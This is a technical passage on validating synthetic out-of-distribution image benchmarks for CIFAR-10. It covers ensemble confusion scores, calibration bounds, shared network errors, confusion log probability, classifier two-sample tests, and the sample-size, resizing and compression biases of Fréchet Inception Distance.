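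The evidence is stronger for a shifted set. If an ensemble assigns 90% of the images labelled "truck" to the truck class, when guessing would give 10%, the images must contain something that networks associate with trucks. This could be a characteristic colour or background rather than a truck that a person could see. A strong diagonal in the confusion matrix therefore shows that the images retain information about the label, but it doesn't show whether the object is still recognisable.

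### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

A confusion matrix counts each image under one predicted class and omits how the ensemble arrived at it. Four invented cases for an image labelled "truck" show what information is lost.

| Predictions of the six networks | Cell in the truck row | Do the networks agree? | Are they confident? | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truck, at 95% | Truck | Yes | Yes | The image still shows a truck |
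| All ship, at 95% | Ship | Yes | Yes | Wrong label, shared shortcut or a new object that resembles a ship |
| Three ship and three frog, at 95% | Ship or frog | No | Yes | Conflicting features |
| All ship, at 20% | Ship | Yes | No | Hardly any recognisable features |

Accuracy depends on the assigned label, so a wrong label can lower it even when the networks classify the image correctly. The networks' agreement and confidence do not depend on the label, so they can show that the networks treat an image as familiar, but not whether its label is correct.

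*ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates methods that predict accuracy on OOD data without labels. Agreement between models had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images. The correlation was higher on RxRx1 even though confidence was much less well calibrated there. But a high rank correlation only means that agreement puts results in nearly the right order. The correlation would stay high even if every network made the same additional mistakes, the kind of error that is most important for a validation test to detect.

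### The confusion score

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, combined an ensemble's disagreement and indecision into one number per image. They averaged the softmax outputs of several ResNets after each epoch (one pass through the training data), computed the entropy of that average, and then took the mean over epochs:

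$$s(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} H\big[\bar p_e(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\bar p_e$ is the ensemble's average prediction after epoch $e$, and $E$ is the number of epochs. The score ranges from 0 to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for ten classes. Averaging over epochs reduces noise, since the entropy for a single difficult image fluctuated widely during training. Averaging also gives low scores to images that the networks learn to classify early. Unlike MI, the score does not subtract the members' own entropies, so it is high both when every member spreads its prediction across classes and when members confidently predict different classes.

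Şimşek and colleagues applied it to the CIFAR-10 test set and three other datasets with the same ten classes. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets, and CINIC-10 adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies below are averages over ten networks after 100 epochs of training without the random crops and flips that normally raise CIFAR-10 accuracy.

| Dataset | Mean confusion score | Accuracy |
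|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

The score rises as accuracy falls, except that CIFAR-10.1 has a slightly higher score and slightly higher accuracy than CIFAR-10.2. All four datasets are meant to show the same classes, so a higher score is not evidence of new classes. A benchmark maker who treated high ensemble uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliar content would wrongly conclude that CINIC-10 departs from CIFAR-10's classes.

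Most of the accuracy lost on the three other datasets came from images with high scores. The low-score mistakes are more revealing for validation, because the networks consistently predicted the same class, which differed from the assigned one. Some labels were wrong. For example, many of the "trucks" were cars. In other cases the networks had learned a misleading cue, and classified planes over the sea as ships, dogs with pointed ears as cats, and birds with spread wings against a blue sky as planes. The score could not separate wrong labels from misleading cues, and Şimşek and colleagues concluded that this requires understanding the context or manual inspection.

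They also used the score to predict accuracy on each of the three other datasets without using that dataset's labels. They sorted images into 40 bins by score, measured the accuracy in each bin on the CIFAR-10 test set, and weighted those accuracies by the new dataset's share of images in each bin. The prediction was most accurate for CIFAR-10.1 and least accurate for CINIC-10, which has the most labeling errors.

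This suggests a further check for shifted sets. If the measured accuracy is far below the accuracy predicted from the scores, the networks probably agree on a label other than the assigned one more often than they do on real test images. A person should first inspect the images where this happens.

### What the calibration errors imply about shifted labels

Mukhoti and colleagues' calibration results give a rough figure for "broadly match". As explained earlier, a network that is overconfident in every bin has an accuracy of at most 100% minus its ECE. The last column of the table gives this limit for each network. Mukhoti and colleagues do not report these accuracies, so the limits are deduced by assuming that each network is overconfident in every bin.

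| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test set | ECE on shifted CIFAR-10 | Highest possible accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.66% | 51.55% | 48.45% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.34% | 50.07% | 49.93% |
| ResNet-110 | 95.50% | 52.16% | 47.84% |
| VGG-16 | 93.81% | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.33% | 49.64% | 50.36% |
| Inception-v3 | 95.25% | 52.84% | 47.16% |

The assumption is plausible, since Mukhoti and colleagues expected confident mistakes and found them on shifted ImageNet, though with different networks. If some bins were underconfident, each percentage point they added to the ECE would raise the limit on accuracy by one point, because only the overconfident part of the ECE restricts accuracy. If they added 10 points, an ECE of 50% would limit accuracy to 60%. If every bin is overconfident but average confidence is below 100%, accuracy is lower than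 the limit. For example, a network with an average confidence of 90% and an ECE of 50% would then have an accuracy of 40%.

Each network's accuracy therefore probably falls by at least 45 percentage points between the test set and the shifted set. The networks that Şimşek and colleagues trained lost 26 points between the CIFAR-10 test set and CINIC-10, but they started from a lower accuracy, so the comparison is rough.

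A confusion matrix can show a visible diagonal even at 50% accuracy. If the errors spread evenly over the nine other classes, each of those cells holds 5.6% of its row, and the diagonal cell is nine times as large. "Broadly match" could fairly describe such a matrix, even though half the predictions differ from the labels.

The limit applies to single networks, but the confusion matrix came from an ensemble, which can be more accurate. If six networks were each right half the time, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, their most common answer, with ties broken at random, would be right about 82% of the time. If all six were wrong on the same images and chose the same wrong classes, it would be right only 50% of the time. The strength of the ensemble's diagonal therefore depends heavily on how many errors the networks share. Publishing the ensemble's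 accuracy next to the matrix would have shown whether, and by how much, it beat single networks.

### New networks of the same six architectures

The networks used for validation also need to be independent of those used to make the images. The published paper notes that the testing ensembles differ from the training ones, but it lists the same six architectures for both. Mukhoti and colleagues probably trained those architectures again from new random weights.

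A generator optimised against six particular networks can produce images on which only those networks disagree, because of accidents in their weights. If newly trained networks also predict labels other than the assigned ones, the effect is not limited to such accidents.

The new networks still share the old ones' training photographs, architectures and probably their training recipe. If networks trained on CIFAR-10 learn to associate a sea background with "ship", the retrained ones will learn the same association. This weakens the near-OOD check in particular, because the generator and filter had already selected images on which these architectures disagree. The result was not fully guaranteed, since the filter would keep an image that five networks assigned to its original class and one did not, and that image would be counted on the diagonal. For shifted images, the objective rewarded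 agreement on any class, so a match with the original label was less certain in advance.

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) reports how often retrained networks make the same mistakes. Its ResNet-22 networks started from different random weights and trained on the same half of the CIFAR-10 training set. For a pair of networks and a test image, the probability that both were wrong and chose the same class was 0.105, and the probability that both were wrong and chose different classes was 0.081. So when both were wrong, they chose the same class 56% of the time, compared with 11% if each had picked one of the nine wrong classes at random. For VGG-11 networks the figure was 60%.

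Starting from new random weights affected how often networks made the same mistake. Hepburn and colleagues also sampled ResNets from a single region of weight space, between two networks that had started from the same weights. When two of these ResNets misclassified the same image, they chose the same class 81% of the time. These results come from real test photographs, and the overlap may be smaller on generated images selected for disagreement.

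Varying the architecture does not eliminate shared errors either. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of model on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Every model misclassified 1,156 of these (65%) in all five runs, each with a different random seed. Almost all the pixels that every model misclassified belonged to two classes, which the total error rate would not have shown.

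Research on language models suggests the same, although the task is different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often gave the same answer. This agreement was higher between models with a shared architecture and between more accurate models. Choosing the most accurate classifiers for a validation ensemble may therefore increase the overlap in their remaining mistakes.

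*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the errors of probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Disagreement with a second probe exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, and the two probes shared the rest. Taking the second probe from a different model family changed the shared error by less than one percentage point.

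### Finding a more independent validator

A better validator would be trained on different data and could output "none of these". A model such as CLIP meets the first condition better than another CIFAR-10 network does, and it can compare an image with class names outside the original ten. It can still share biases with other networks. Caglar and colleagues studied a group of models, including CLIP, that an existing benchmark ranks as most similar to people in which images they misclassify. When these models confused two classes, they were more lopsided than people in how often they mistook one class for the other rather than the reverse.

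People are the more independent choice. The usual measure of overlap is error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the observers' accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance. If the observed rate is 94%, $\kappa$ is only 0.37. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. Human labels should therefore expose many mistakes that networks share.

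For a near-OOD set, annotators should see the images without their assigned labels and label each one as one of the ten classes, "something else" or "nothing recognisable". Most answers should be one of the last two. The same procedure works for a shifted set, where the answers should match the original labels.

Human judgments become less reliable as distortions grow stronger. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people agreed considerably less on their wrong answers under the most severe distortions than under milder ones. Several people should therefore label each shifted image. If they cannot agree on what it shows, there is no sound basis for counting a network's answer as an error.

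## Confusion log probability and classifiers trained on both datasets

The confusion log probability (CLP) measures how close an OOD set is to CIFAR-10, using an ensemble trained on both datasets. An ensemble trained only on CIFAR-10 has to assign every image to one of ten classes, but one also trained on the OOD images and their classes can choose "apple" or "house number" instead. A higher probability for the CIFAR-10 classes on OOD images indicates that the OOD set is closer. CLP is less reliable for synthetic sets, because networks trained on both datasets can learn to recognise the generator.

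### Computing CLP

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed CLP as a measure of how difficult an OOD detection task is. The first step is to join the two labelled datasets and train an ensemble on all the classes of both. The ensemble then receives held-out OOD images. Adding its average softmax outputs $\bar p(y \mid x)$ over the ID classes gives $q(x)$, the probability that it assigns to the ID side for image $x$:

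$$q(x) = \sum_{y\,\in\,\text{ID classes}} \bar p(y \mid x)$$

CLP is the log of the mean of this probability over the $M$ OOD test images $x_1, \dots, x_M$:

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q(x_i)\right)$$

If the ensemble gives the CIFAR-10 classes a total probability of 20% for a picture of a wolf and 0% for a picture of an apple, the mean is 10% and the CLP of the two pictures is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. A CLP near 0 means the ensemble mistakes most OOD images for ID images, and a very negative CLP means it rarely does.

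Winkens and colleagues used the same ensemble for every pair of datasets. It consisted of five ResNet-34 networks, differing only in their random starting weights, each trained on the combined data of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, the scene photographs of Places365 and random noise. All 486 classes appeared equally often in training. A network that had learned nothing about images would therefore give the ten CIFAR-10 classes 10/486 of its probability, a CLP of -3.9, and the hundred CIFAR-100 classes 100/486, a CLP of -1.6. The baseline CLP thus depends on the number of classes in the ID dataset.

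CLP is asymmetric because it uses only OOD images and sums only the probabilities of ID classes. CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks and buses, which resemble CIFAR-10's trucks and automobiles, but also oranges and oak trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, some OOD classes are very close and others are far away. When CIFAR-100 is the ID data instead, the OOD classes are CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which are all moderately close to something in CIFAR-100.

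### Ranges and what an average hides

Computing the CLP separately for each OOD class shows this spread. The table below converts the values to probabilities, assuming natural logarithms because Winkens and colleagues do not specify the base. The last column gives their detector's AUROC.

| ID data | OOD data | CLP of the OOD classes | Probability given to ID classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
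| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | -4.5 to -2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | -7.4 to -0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | -13.1 to -4.0 | 0.0002% to 1.8% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | -12.1 to -7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | 99.5% |

A single CLP for all of CIFAR-100 would hide the difference between a class at 45% and one at 0.06%. If five of a hundred equally large classes were at 45% and the rest at 0.06%, the mean would be 2.3% and the CLP would be -3.8, the same as if every class were at 2.3%. The few closest classes dominate because CLP averages probabilities before taking the log. Averaging the hundred separate CLPs would instead give -7.1.

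The spread also affects comparisons between detectors. Winkens and colleagues tested contrastive training, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image and separate different images. Its advantage was largest, at 18 AUROC points, for images whose own CLP was between -5 and 0.

The very low values are less trustworthy. The ensemble almost never confused SVHN with CIFAR-10, so its estimate of 0.0006% (about one in 180,000) depends entirely on how well calibrated the softmax is for extreme probabilities. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well CLP can rank far datasets.

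They describe CLP as capturing visual rather than semantic similarity. When they grouped classes by how often the ensemble confused them, oranges and apples landed closer to the house numbers than to the rest of CIFAR-100. CLP therefore doesn't separate the two claims behind a near-OOD set, that its classes are new and that its images look like the training data. A high CLP would fit images of new classes that resemble trucks, but also images of trucks.

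### The cut-off at 6.5

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, used CLP to sort pairs of datasets into three categories. Ignoring the minus sign, they called a pair far if its whole CLP range was above 6.5, near if the whole range was below 6.5, and "near & far" if the range included 6.5. They chose the 6.5 threshold by hand to separate the datasets in their study.

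Their ranges are not comparable with those of Winkens and colleagues. They computed one CLP for each ID class, averaged over the whole OOD set, whereas Winkens and colleagues computed one for each OOD class and summed the probabilities of all ID classes. Multiplying the probabilities at both ends of a range by the number of ID classes gives bounds on the total probability assigned to the ID classes.

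| ID data | OOD data | CLP of the ID classes | Category under the rule | Total probability given to ID classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | -4.80 to -3.53 | Near | 8% to 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | -7.74 to -4.94 | Near & far | 4% to 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | -7.25 to -6.27 | Near & far | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | -9.08 to -7.52 | Far | 1.1% to 5.4% |

The rule makes ID datasets with many classes look more distant, because each class gets a smaller share of the total probability. If every ID class has a CLP of -6.5, the total is 1.5% with ten classes and 15% with a hundred. This may be why the two papers classify the CIFAR pairs in opposite ways. Winkens and colleagues call CIFAR-10 near when CIFAR-100 is the ID data and describe the reverse pair as a mixture of near and far, while the rule gives the opposite result. Keshtmand and colleagues also depart from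 their rule when they discuss CIFAR-10 and SVHN as a far pair, although its CLP range includes -6.5.

The choice of ensemble also affects these probabilities. Keshtmand and colleagues used three ResNet-18 networks, which gave the CIFAR-10 classes at least 0.7% of the probability on SVHN images. Winkens and colleagues trained a larger ensemble, which gave those classes at most 0.05% on the same datasets, at least 14 times less.

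The 6.5 cut-off therefore does not carry over to other studies. A study could set a defensible cut-off by running familiar near and far datasets through the same ensemble as the new set, with the same number of ID classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid choosing a value by hand and instead use a clustering algorithm to group datasets by other distances. The groups still depend on the ID data. SVHN is in the middle group for both CIFAR datasets but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet.

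### The classifier two-sample test

CLP depends on whether networks can tell ID images from OOD images, and a standard statistical test measures this directly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

1. Label the images of one dataset 0 and those of the other 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
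3. Train a classifier to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare this accuracy with chance.

If both datasets come from the same distribution, each of the classifier's answers is correct with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Its accuracy on $n$ test images is then approximately normal with mean $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and variance $\tfrac{1}{4n}$. For 20,000 test images the standard deviation is 0.35 percentage points, so an accuracy above 50.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For 200 images the threshold is 55.8%.

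Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit the basic idea to Jerome Friedman. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes his original version as training a classifier on all the data and comparing the scores it gives to the two samples. It also criticises the version based on accuracy, because the training images cannot count towards the result and because counting right and wrong answers makes the test weak. Under the power formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive, if a classifier's true accuracy is 51%, the test detects the difference about 16% of the time with 1,000 test images and 88% of the time with 20,000.

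A near-OOD benchmark is supposed to differ from the training data, so a statistically significant difference is expected and doesn't show that the benchmark differs in the intended way.

A classifier accuracy of 50% would not prove that two sets are equivalent either. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* that another classifier might still tell the sets apart, and that a generator that returned almost exact copies of the real images could pass the test without producing anything new.

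### Recognising the generator

Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the test to images from DCGAN, the type of generator that Mukhoti and colleagues later used for MNIST. On raw pixels, the accuracy was nearly perfect regardless of how good the images looked, because the generator left faint checkerboard patterns. They then ran the test on features from a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet photographs, so that it would depend more on what makes an image look natural. This let them rank generators by quality.

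Rafi and colleagues first measured how small a difference a classifier can detect. They made barely visible changes to MNIST images, for example by reducing 256 grey levels to 64. Classifiers separated the altered images from the originals with more than 90% accuracy. Each altered image still showed the same digit, so high accuracy does not indicate whether the classes have changed.

They then tried to remove generator traces by discarding detail, and trained new classifiers each time. Classifiers distinguishing ImageNet photographs from images of the same classes made by four text-to-image generators were still 69% to 81% accurate on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. At one pixel, which retains little more than the average colour, accuracy was 59% to 69%. For generated faces, outlines alone gave an accuracy of 92% to 99.8%. Blurring or shrinking a benchmark's images therefore does not reliably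 make the comparison fair. These results also show that generated images differ from photographs in colour and layout as well as in fine patterns.

CIFAKE (Bird and Lotfi, 2023) is the closest case to the CIFAR-10 benchmark. It combines CIFAR-10 with 60,000 images of the same ten classes generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. Bird and Lotfi trained a small convolutional network that distinguished the real images from the synthetic ones with 92.98% accuracy. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced its predictions often left out the object and highlighted small flaws in the background. Resizing may explain part of the accuracy, because Bird and Lotfi generated the synthetic images at 512 pixels and shrank them to 32.

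But the objects in CIFAKE also differ from those in CIFAR-10. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, used features from the DINOv3 network to compare CIFAKE with images from EDM, another diffusion model. On a two-dimensional map of these features, the centre of the generated frogs was 3.60 units from the centre of the real frogs for CIFAKE and 0.38 for EDM. Such maps distort distances, but classifiers trained on CIFAKE also recognised real images less well than classifiers trained on the EDM images, and frogs were among the worst classes. A classifier that separates CIFAKE from CIFAR-10 can therefore use traces of the generator, differences in what the images show, or both.

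Error rates give a rough idea of the effect on CLP. If the average probability a classifier assigns to the ID side is about the same as its error rate, the 7% error on CIFAKE corresponds to a CLP of -2.7. The stronger networks that Khan and colleagues trained on newer generated images had error rates of 0.1% to 3%, which correspond to CLPs of -6.9 to -3.5. All these images are meant to show CIFAR-10's own classes, but at -6.9 they would seem almost as far from CIFAR-10 as the most distant class in CIFAR-100.

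### Adding generated ID images

The remedy is to add ordinary generated images of the ID classes to the training data, with the same labels as the photographs. The classifier then cannot identify an image as OOD merely because it was generated, and has to rely on other differences.

Suppose a generator produces a near-OOD set in which 30% of the images show a whole object and the rest show scrambled parts. When it generates ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 80% show whole objects and the rest are scrambled. If the classifier's only ID images are photographs, it can tell the generated images from the photographs and give the near-OOD set an average ID probability of, say, 0.1%.

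Now the classifier also trains on equal numbers of ordinary generated images and near-OOD images. Suppose it can tell only whether a generated image shows a whole object. Its best estimate of the ID probability is then $0.8/(0.8+0.3) \approx 73\%$ for a whole object and $0.2/(0.2+0.7) \approx 22\%$ for a scrambled image. The average ID probability over the near-OOD set is $0.3 \times 73\% + 0.7 \times 22\% \approx 37\%$. House numbers from the same generator would remain easy to separate because their content also differs.

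| Generated OOD set | CLP with photographs only | CLP with generated ID images added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects and scrambled parts | -6.9 | -1.0 |
| House numbers | -6.9 | -6.9 |

A large rise in CLP shows that the earlier value was mostly due to the generator. The images then need inspection, because the whole objects may belong to CIFAR-10 classes.

If CLP stays low, the cause is less certain. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their near-OOD generators with two extra terms in the objective, and these generators may leave traces that an ordinary BigGAN does not. Also, if there were ten times as many near-OOD images as ordinary generated ones, being generated would again be good evidence that an image is OOD.

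A quicker check, which needs no retraining, is to give ordinary BigGAN images of trucks to a classifier trained only on photographs and near-OOD images. If the classifier labels most of them OOD, it is responding to the generator.

### OOD images without class labels

CLP also requires class labels for the OOD images, and images generated from noise may have none. Mukhoti and colleagues' near-OOD images probably inherited a class from the generator's input, but a label such as "truck" is doubtful for patches that are not supposed to show a truck.

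The formula adds up only the probabilities of the ID classes, so one solution is to put all the generated images in a single OOD class. Winkens and colleagues treated random noise this way. The CLP then depends heavily on how often that class appears in training. If ten ID classes and one OOD class all appear equally often, an ensemble that cannot distinguish the datasets gives the ID classes 10/11 of the probability, a CLP of -0.1. If ID and OOD images appear equally often, the same ensemble gives the ID classes half, a CLP of -0.7.

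With a single class, there is also no class-wise range, but CLPs for individual images can still show whether a few are much closer to the training data than the rest. The two-sample test avoids the labelling problem because it needs only each image's source dataset.

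## Computing and estimating Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes both sets of images through one fixed network and compares the means and covariances of the resulting features. Unlike CLP, it needs no class labels for the generated images and no newly trained classifier. The score depends on the number of images, the resizing method and the file format. These details matter for the CIFAR-10 benchmark because its near-OOD set scored only slightly better than CIFAR-100.

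### From images to a distance

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Resize every image in both sets to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs.
2. Run each image through the network and keep the 2,048 features it computes just before its final layer.
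3. For each set, compute the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair.
4. Put the two means and the two covariance matrices into the formula

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ means the matrix square root. The first term measures how far apart the means are. The second is 0 if the covariance matrices are equal.

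Fréchet Inception Distance is named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who published a paper on the distance between two probability distributions in 1957 (Wu, 2026, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*). For two Gaussians, the formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared distance that points drawn from one Gaussian would have to move to become a sample from the other.

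With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, the distance is $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$.

With more than one feature, the distance also depends on the correlations between features. Suppose two features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in one set and -0.8 in the other. The distance is then 1.6, although neither feature on its own differs between the sets.

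### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Mukhoti and colleagues measured FID from the CIFAR-10 training set. Their near-OOD set had a slightly lower FID than CIFAR-100 and a much lower FID than SVHN. Their shifted set had a higher FID than most, but not all, of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions at the highest intensity. They showed the scores in a bar chart and did not state the values, the numbers of images or the resizing method in the main text.

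FID scores are informative only when compared with those of familiar datasets, because FID has no fixed unit. Doubling every feature value would quadruple the score. In the preprint, Mukhoti and colleagues also plotted the CIFAR-10 test set as a baseline.

FID is only a partly independent check. They describe it as independent because they did not use it to train the generators, but training with the LPIPS term had already pushed the near-OOD generator to match training images in the features of another pretrained classifier.

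A measurement error of a few points would not erase the large gap between the near-OOD set and SVHN, but it could erase or reverse the slight advantage over CIFAR-100.

### Why small samples raise the score

Smaller samples inflate FID, so scores computed from different numbers of images can be misleading to compare. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) compared CIFAR-10's training and test sets using 10,000 images from each and reported an FID of about 8.1. That score should be close to 0, and most of it comes from the smaller sample. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) reported 8.26 for a BigGAN trained on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 generated images. The similar scores therefore don't show that BigGAN's images resemble the training photographs about as closely as the real test photographs do.

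The estimate is too high on average because two finite samples never have exactly the same mean and covariance, and every mismatch adds to the distance. For example, if two samples of ten values of a single feature come from the same standard normal distribution, a formula derived by Bińkowski and colleagues gives an expected distance of 0.31. That is more than the 0.29 between the two different distributions above. With 1,000 values in each sample, the expected distance falls to 0.003.

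Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that with $d$ features and $n$ images, the worst-case bias of the estimate is proportional to $d^2/n$. Doubling the number of features therefore requires four times as many images to keep the same bias. The variance is much smaller, so repeated estimates can agree closely and still all be too high.

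Bias can also reverse a ranking. Chong and Forsyth showed that the FID from $N$ generated images is approximately

$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images and $K$ depends on the generator. They trained two DCGANs with the same architecture on photographs of celebrities, and which of the two scored better depended on $N$. Using the same number of images for every set is therefore necessary but does not guarantee a fair comparison.

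Bińkowski and colleagues built an example with known true distances. They measured how far two artificial distributions, A and B, were from a third, using 2,048 features with roughly the shape of Inception features.

| | A | B | Closer to the third distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1123.0 | 1114.8 | B |
| Average estimate from 50,000 samples | 1133.7 | 1136.2 | A |
| Average estimate from 100,000 samples | 1128.0 | 1126.4 | B |
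| Twice the third row minus the second | 1122.3 | 1116.6 | B |

With 50,000 samples, the order was wrong in all 100 trials. The standard deviations were only 0.2 and 0.5, so the spread of the estimates would not have revealed the error.

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows a simple correction. If the bias is $K/N$, doubling the sample halves it, so subtracting the first estimate from twice the second cancels it. Chong and Forsyth use a more stable version of this. From 50,000 images, they compute FID at 15 sample sizes of at least 5,000, fit a straight line against $1/N$, and read off the value where $1/N$ is 0. They tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the score for 100,000, and found the predictions very accurate.

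Rankings often stay the same despite the bias. In *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026), cutting the sample from 50,000 to 25,000 images raised the scores by 0.66 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and left the order of the methods unchanged. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less reliable because it covers such different kinds of images. If $K$ is larger for CIFAR-100 than for the near-OOD set, bias alone could produce a slight advantage.

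Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution, but the newest corrections, two methods from Chen and colleagues, improve on the straight-line method. The first also cancels bias terms in higher powers of $1/n$, and the second estimates the error terms directly. Chen and colleagues tested both on seven ImageNet generators, comparing the results with scores from 300,000 images. With Inception features, the first method needed only 10,000 images to be about as accurate as the straight-line method with 50,000. This would help with CIFAR-10, whose test set has only 10,000 images. The proofs behind these corrections assume Gaussian features and a reference set whose mean and covariance are known exactly.

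### Covariance matrices from small sets

Most of the difficulty is in estimating the covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A sample of $N$ images can vary in at most $N - 1$ independent directions in feature space. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a separate FID for each class would be computed as if the class had exactly zero variance in at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions.

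Extrapolation is not a safe remedy at this size. The derivation of the $1/N$ bias in *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) assumes more images than features. Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi (2024) report in *FLD+* that a stable FID needs over 20,000 images. Filtering can easily reduce a synthetic benchmark below that number, so the relevant count is the number of images left after filtering.

### Resizing and compression

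The more software shrinks an image, the wider the area it should average over. Otherwise fine detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns, an effect called aliasing. Some common image libraries average over a fixed area by default. Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of this by shrinking the same real face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels in different ways. They compared each version with one made by a bicubic filter that widens as the image shrinks more. The table also gives the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), explained below.

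| Resizing method | FID | KID × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear filter that widens correctly | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Bilinear filter in TensorFlow | 4.34 | 4.32 |
| Bilinear filter in PyTorch | 4.36 | 4.31 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 7.54 |

All these scores should be 0, since the photographs are the same. For comparison, the faces generated by StyleGAN2, a strong GAN of the time, had an FID of 2.98 when both sets went through the correct bicubic filter.

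Using one resizing method for both sets avoids this mismatch but does not make scores from different papers comparable. With nearest-pixel resizing of both sets, StyleGAN2's score fell from 2.98 to 2.68. On MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art, it fell from 65.32 to 55.09. Poor resizing destroys some of the detail that would distinguish the two sets.

JPEG compression had an even larger effect. Real 256-pixel face photographs saved at quality 75, the default in a popular Python library, had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, although the two versions looked the same. Compression can also improve the score. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on church photographs stored as JPEGs, its FID was 4.00 when they saved its output losslessly and 3.48 when they saved it as JPEGs.

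CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the FID calculation enlarges them about nine times and avoids the errors that come from shrinking. Those errors can still arise earlier if a benchmark's images were generated at a larger size and then shrunk to match CIFAR-10, as in CIFAKE and GenSyn10. Compression may be a greater danger, because it changed FID more at 256 pixels than at 512. If near-OOD images saved as JPEGs were compared with uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, part of the FID would reflect the difference in file format.

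### What the mean and covariance leave out

Even with unlimited images and perfect resizing, FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose a feature equals -1 in half of one set's images and +1 in the other half. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the same as for a standard normal distribution, so the Fréchet distance between the two is

$$(0 - 0)^2 + (1 - 1)^2 = 0$$

The distributions are different, since a standard normal has most of its values between -1 and +1 and the other set has none there. The true squared Wasserstein-2 distance is about 0.40, larger than in the first worked example. Jeevan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the FID is 0 between a mixture of four Gaussians and a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance.

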